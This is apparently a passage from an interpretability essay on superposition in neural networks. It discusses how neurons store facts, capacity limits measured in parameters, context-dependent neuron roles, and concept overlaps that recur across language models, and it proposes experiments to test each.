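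Ten countries and ten kinds of question, such as the capital, the currency and the largest port, make 100 facts. A model could store these facts with one neuron for each country and one for each kind of question, where each neuron adds 1 to the scores of its ten answers. When the question is about the capital of France, the "France" and "capital" neurons fire, so "Paris" scores 2, 18 other answers score 1, and the remaining 81 score 0. The model can therefore recall any of the 100 facts with 20 neurons, none of which responds to unrelated concepts. With 1,000 neurons, 500 for subjects and 500 for kinds of question, the same scheme covers 250,000 facts.

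Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, and the scheme needs it there if the stream has fewer dimensions than there are answers. The scheme breaks down if a transformer looks up the capital of France and the currency of Japan at the same token, because the currency of France then scores 2 as well. A transformer can avoid this by looking up the two facts at different tokens.

Shone and Dunlap found something similar in a real model, where the neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Whether this counts as superposition depends on what we call a concept. If every fact is a concept, the 20 neurons represent 100 concepts in overlapping patterns, much like the six-concept code. If only the countries and the kinds of question are concepts, there are as many neurons as concepts, so there is no superposition.

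Some facts, such as strangers' telephone numbers, do not divide into rows and columns. The number of weights limits how many of these arbitrary facts a model can store. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for writing facts directly into an MLP, without training, that needs on the order of F log F parameters for F facts. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which trained language models came close to the same rate.

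A million facts would take about 20 million parameters, assuming a constant factor of 1 and a base-2 logarithm. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a classic neuron has 8,192 input and output weights, so 20 million parameters amount to about 2,400 neurons, or about 400 facts per neuron. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reaches a similar conclusion for circuits, whose combined parameters cannot outnumber those of the network. Weights may therefore be the scarce resource, in which case the number of concepts per neuron would be a poor measure of how short of room a model is.

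### Roles that change with context

Training fixes a neuron's weights, but later layers can use its output differently in different texts, as in the earlier example where other parts of the stream separate contracts from apologies.

Researchers could test whether a neuron's role depends on context by holding its activation at 5 and changing only the surrounding text. The role does depend on context if the neuron then makes legal terms more likely in a contract and apologetic terms more likely in a letter. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers suggests that such changes have limits.

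Showing that the sharing adapts to need takes more evidence than showing that a neuron's role depends on context. A neuron might play two roles simply because two later circuits read its output, however much room the model has. If the sharing were adaptive, the neuron's roles would change with the number of concepts active at once. Researchers could test this by comparing texts in which few concepts are active with texts in which many are, and checking whether the neuron takes on a second role only when many are active.

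### Pairings that recur across models

If superposition only requires that concepts rarely occur together, each concept could share a neuron with any of a very large number of others. Cammarata describes this as many almost equally good ways of folding the network, and thinks an observer would learn almost nothing from the resulting groups. Separately trained models should then group concepts differently.

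Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal in the Noise* that overlaps between seemingly unrelated concepts recur across language models, and that a less obvious relation in meaning explains only a minority of these recurring overlaps.

Two models would rarely share many of the same concept pairs by chance. If each model randomly assigned the same 1,000 concepts to 500 neurons, two per neuron, any pair in the first model would have a 1 in 999 chance of also being a pair in the second. The expected number of shared pairs would be about 0.5, so even ten would need an explanation other than chance.

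The same overlap could recur across models without serving any purpose, because they learn from much the same text. Two words that almost never appear, for example, might end up with similar directions in every model because training keeps lowering both their scores and rarely raises either. Gong and colleagues also found the concepts with sparse autoencoders, which can turn regularities of the text into tidy directions even when the network is random. Running the same comparison on untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from this effect.

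Recurrence doesn't clearly favour Cammarata's account either, in which a neuron's concepts develop from one another. If he is right, the concepts in recurring pairs should be related, but for most pairs nobody has found a relation. The relation may be hard to see, or the concepts may share nothing except similar statistics in the training text.

Testing whether the overlap is useful requires a different experiment. Researchers could train two small models, each with a penalty that keeps the directions of one pair of concepts perpendicular. The first model's penalty would apply to a pair whose overlap recurs, and the second's to a pair that normally overlaps just as much but whose overlap does not recur. If the recurring overlap is useful, preventing it should raise the loss more than preventing the other overlap.
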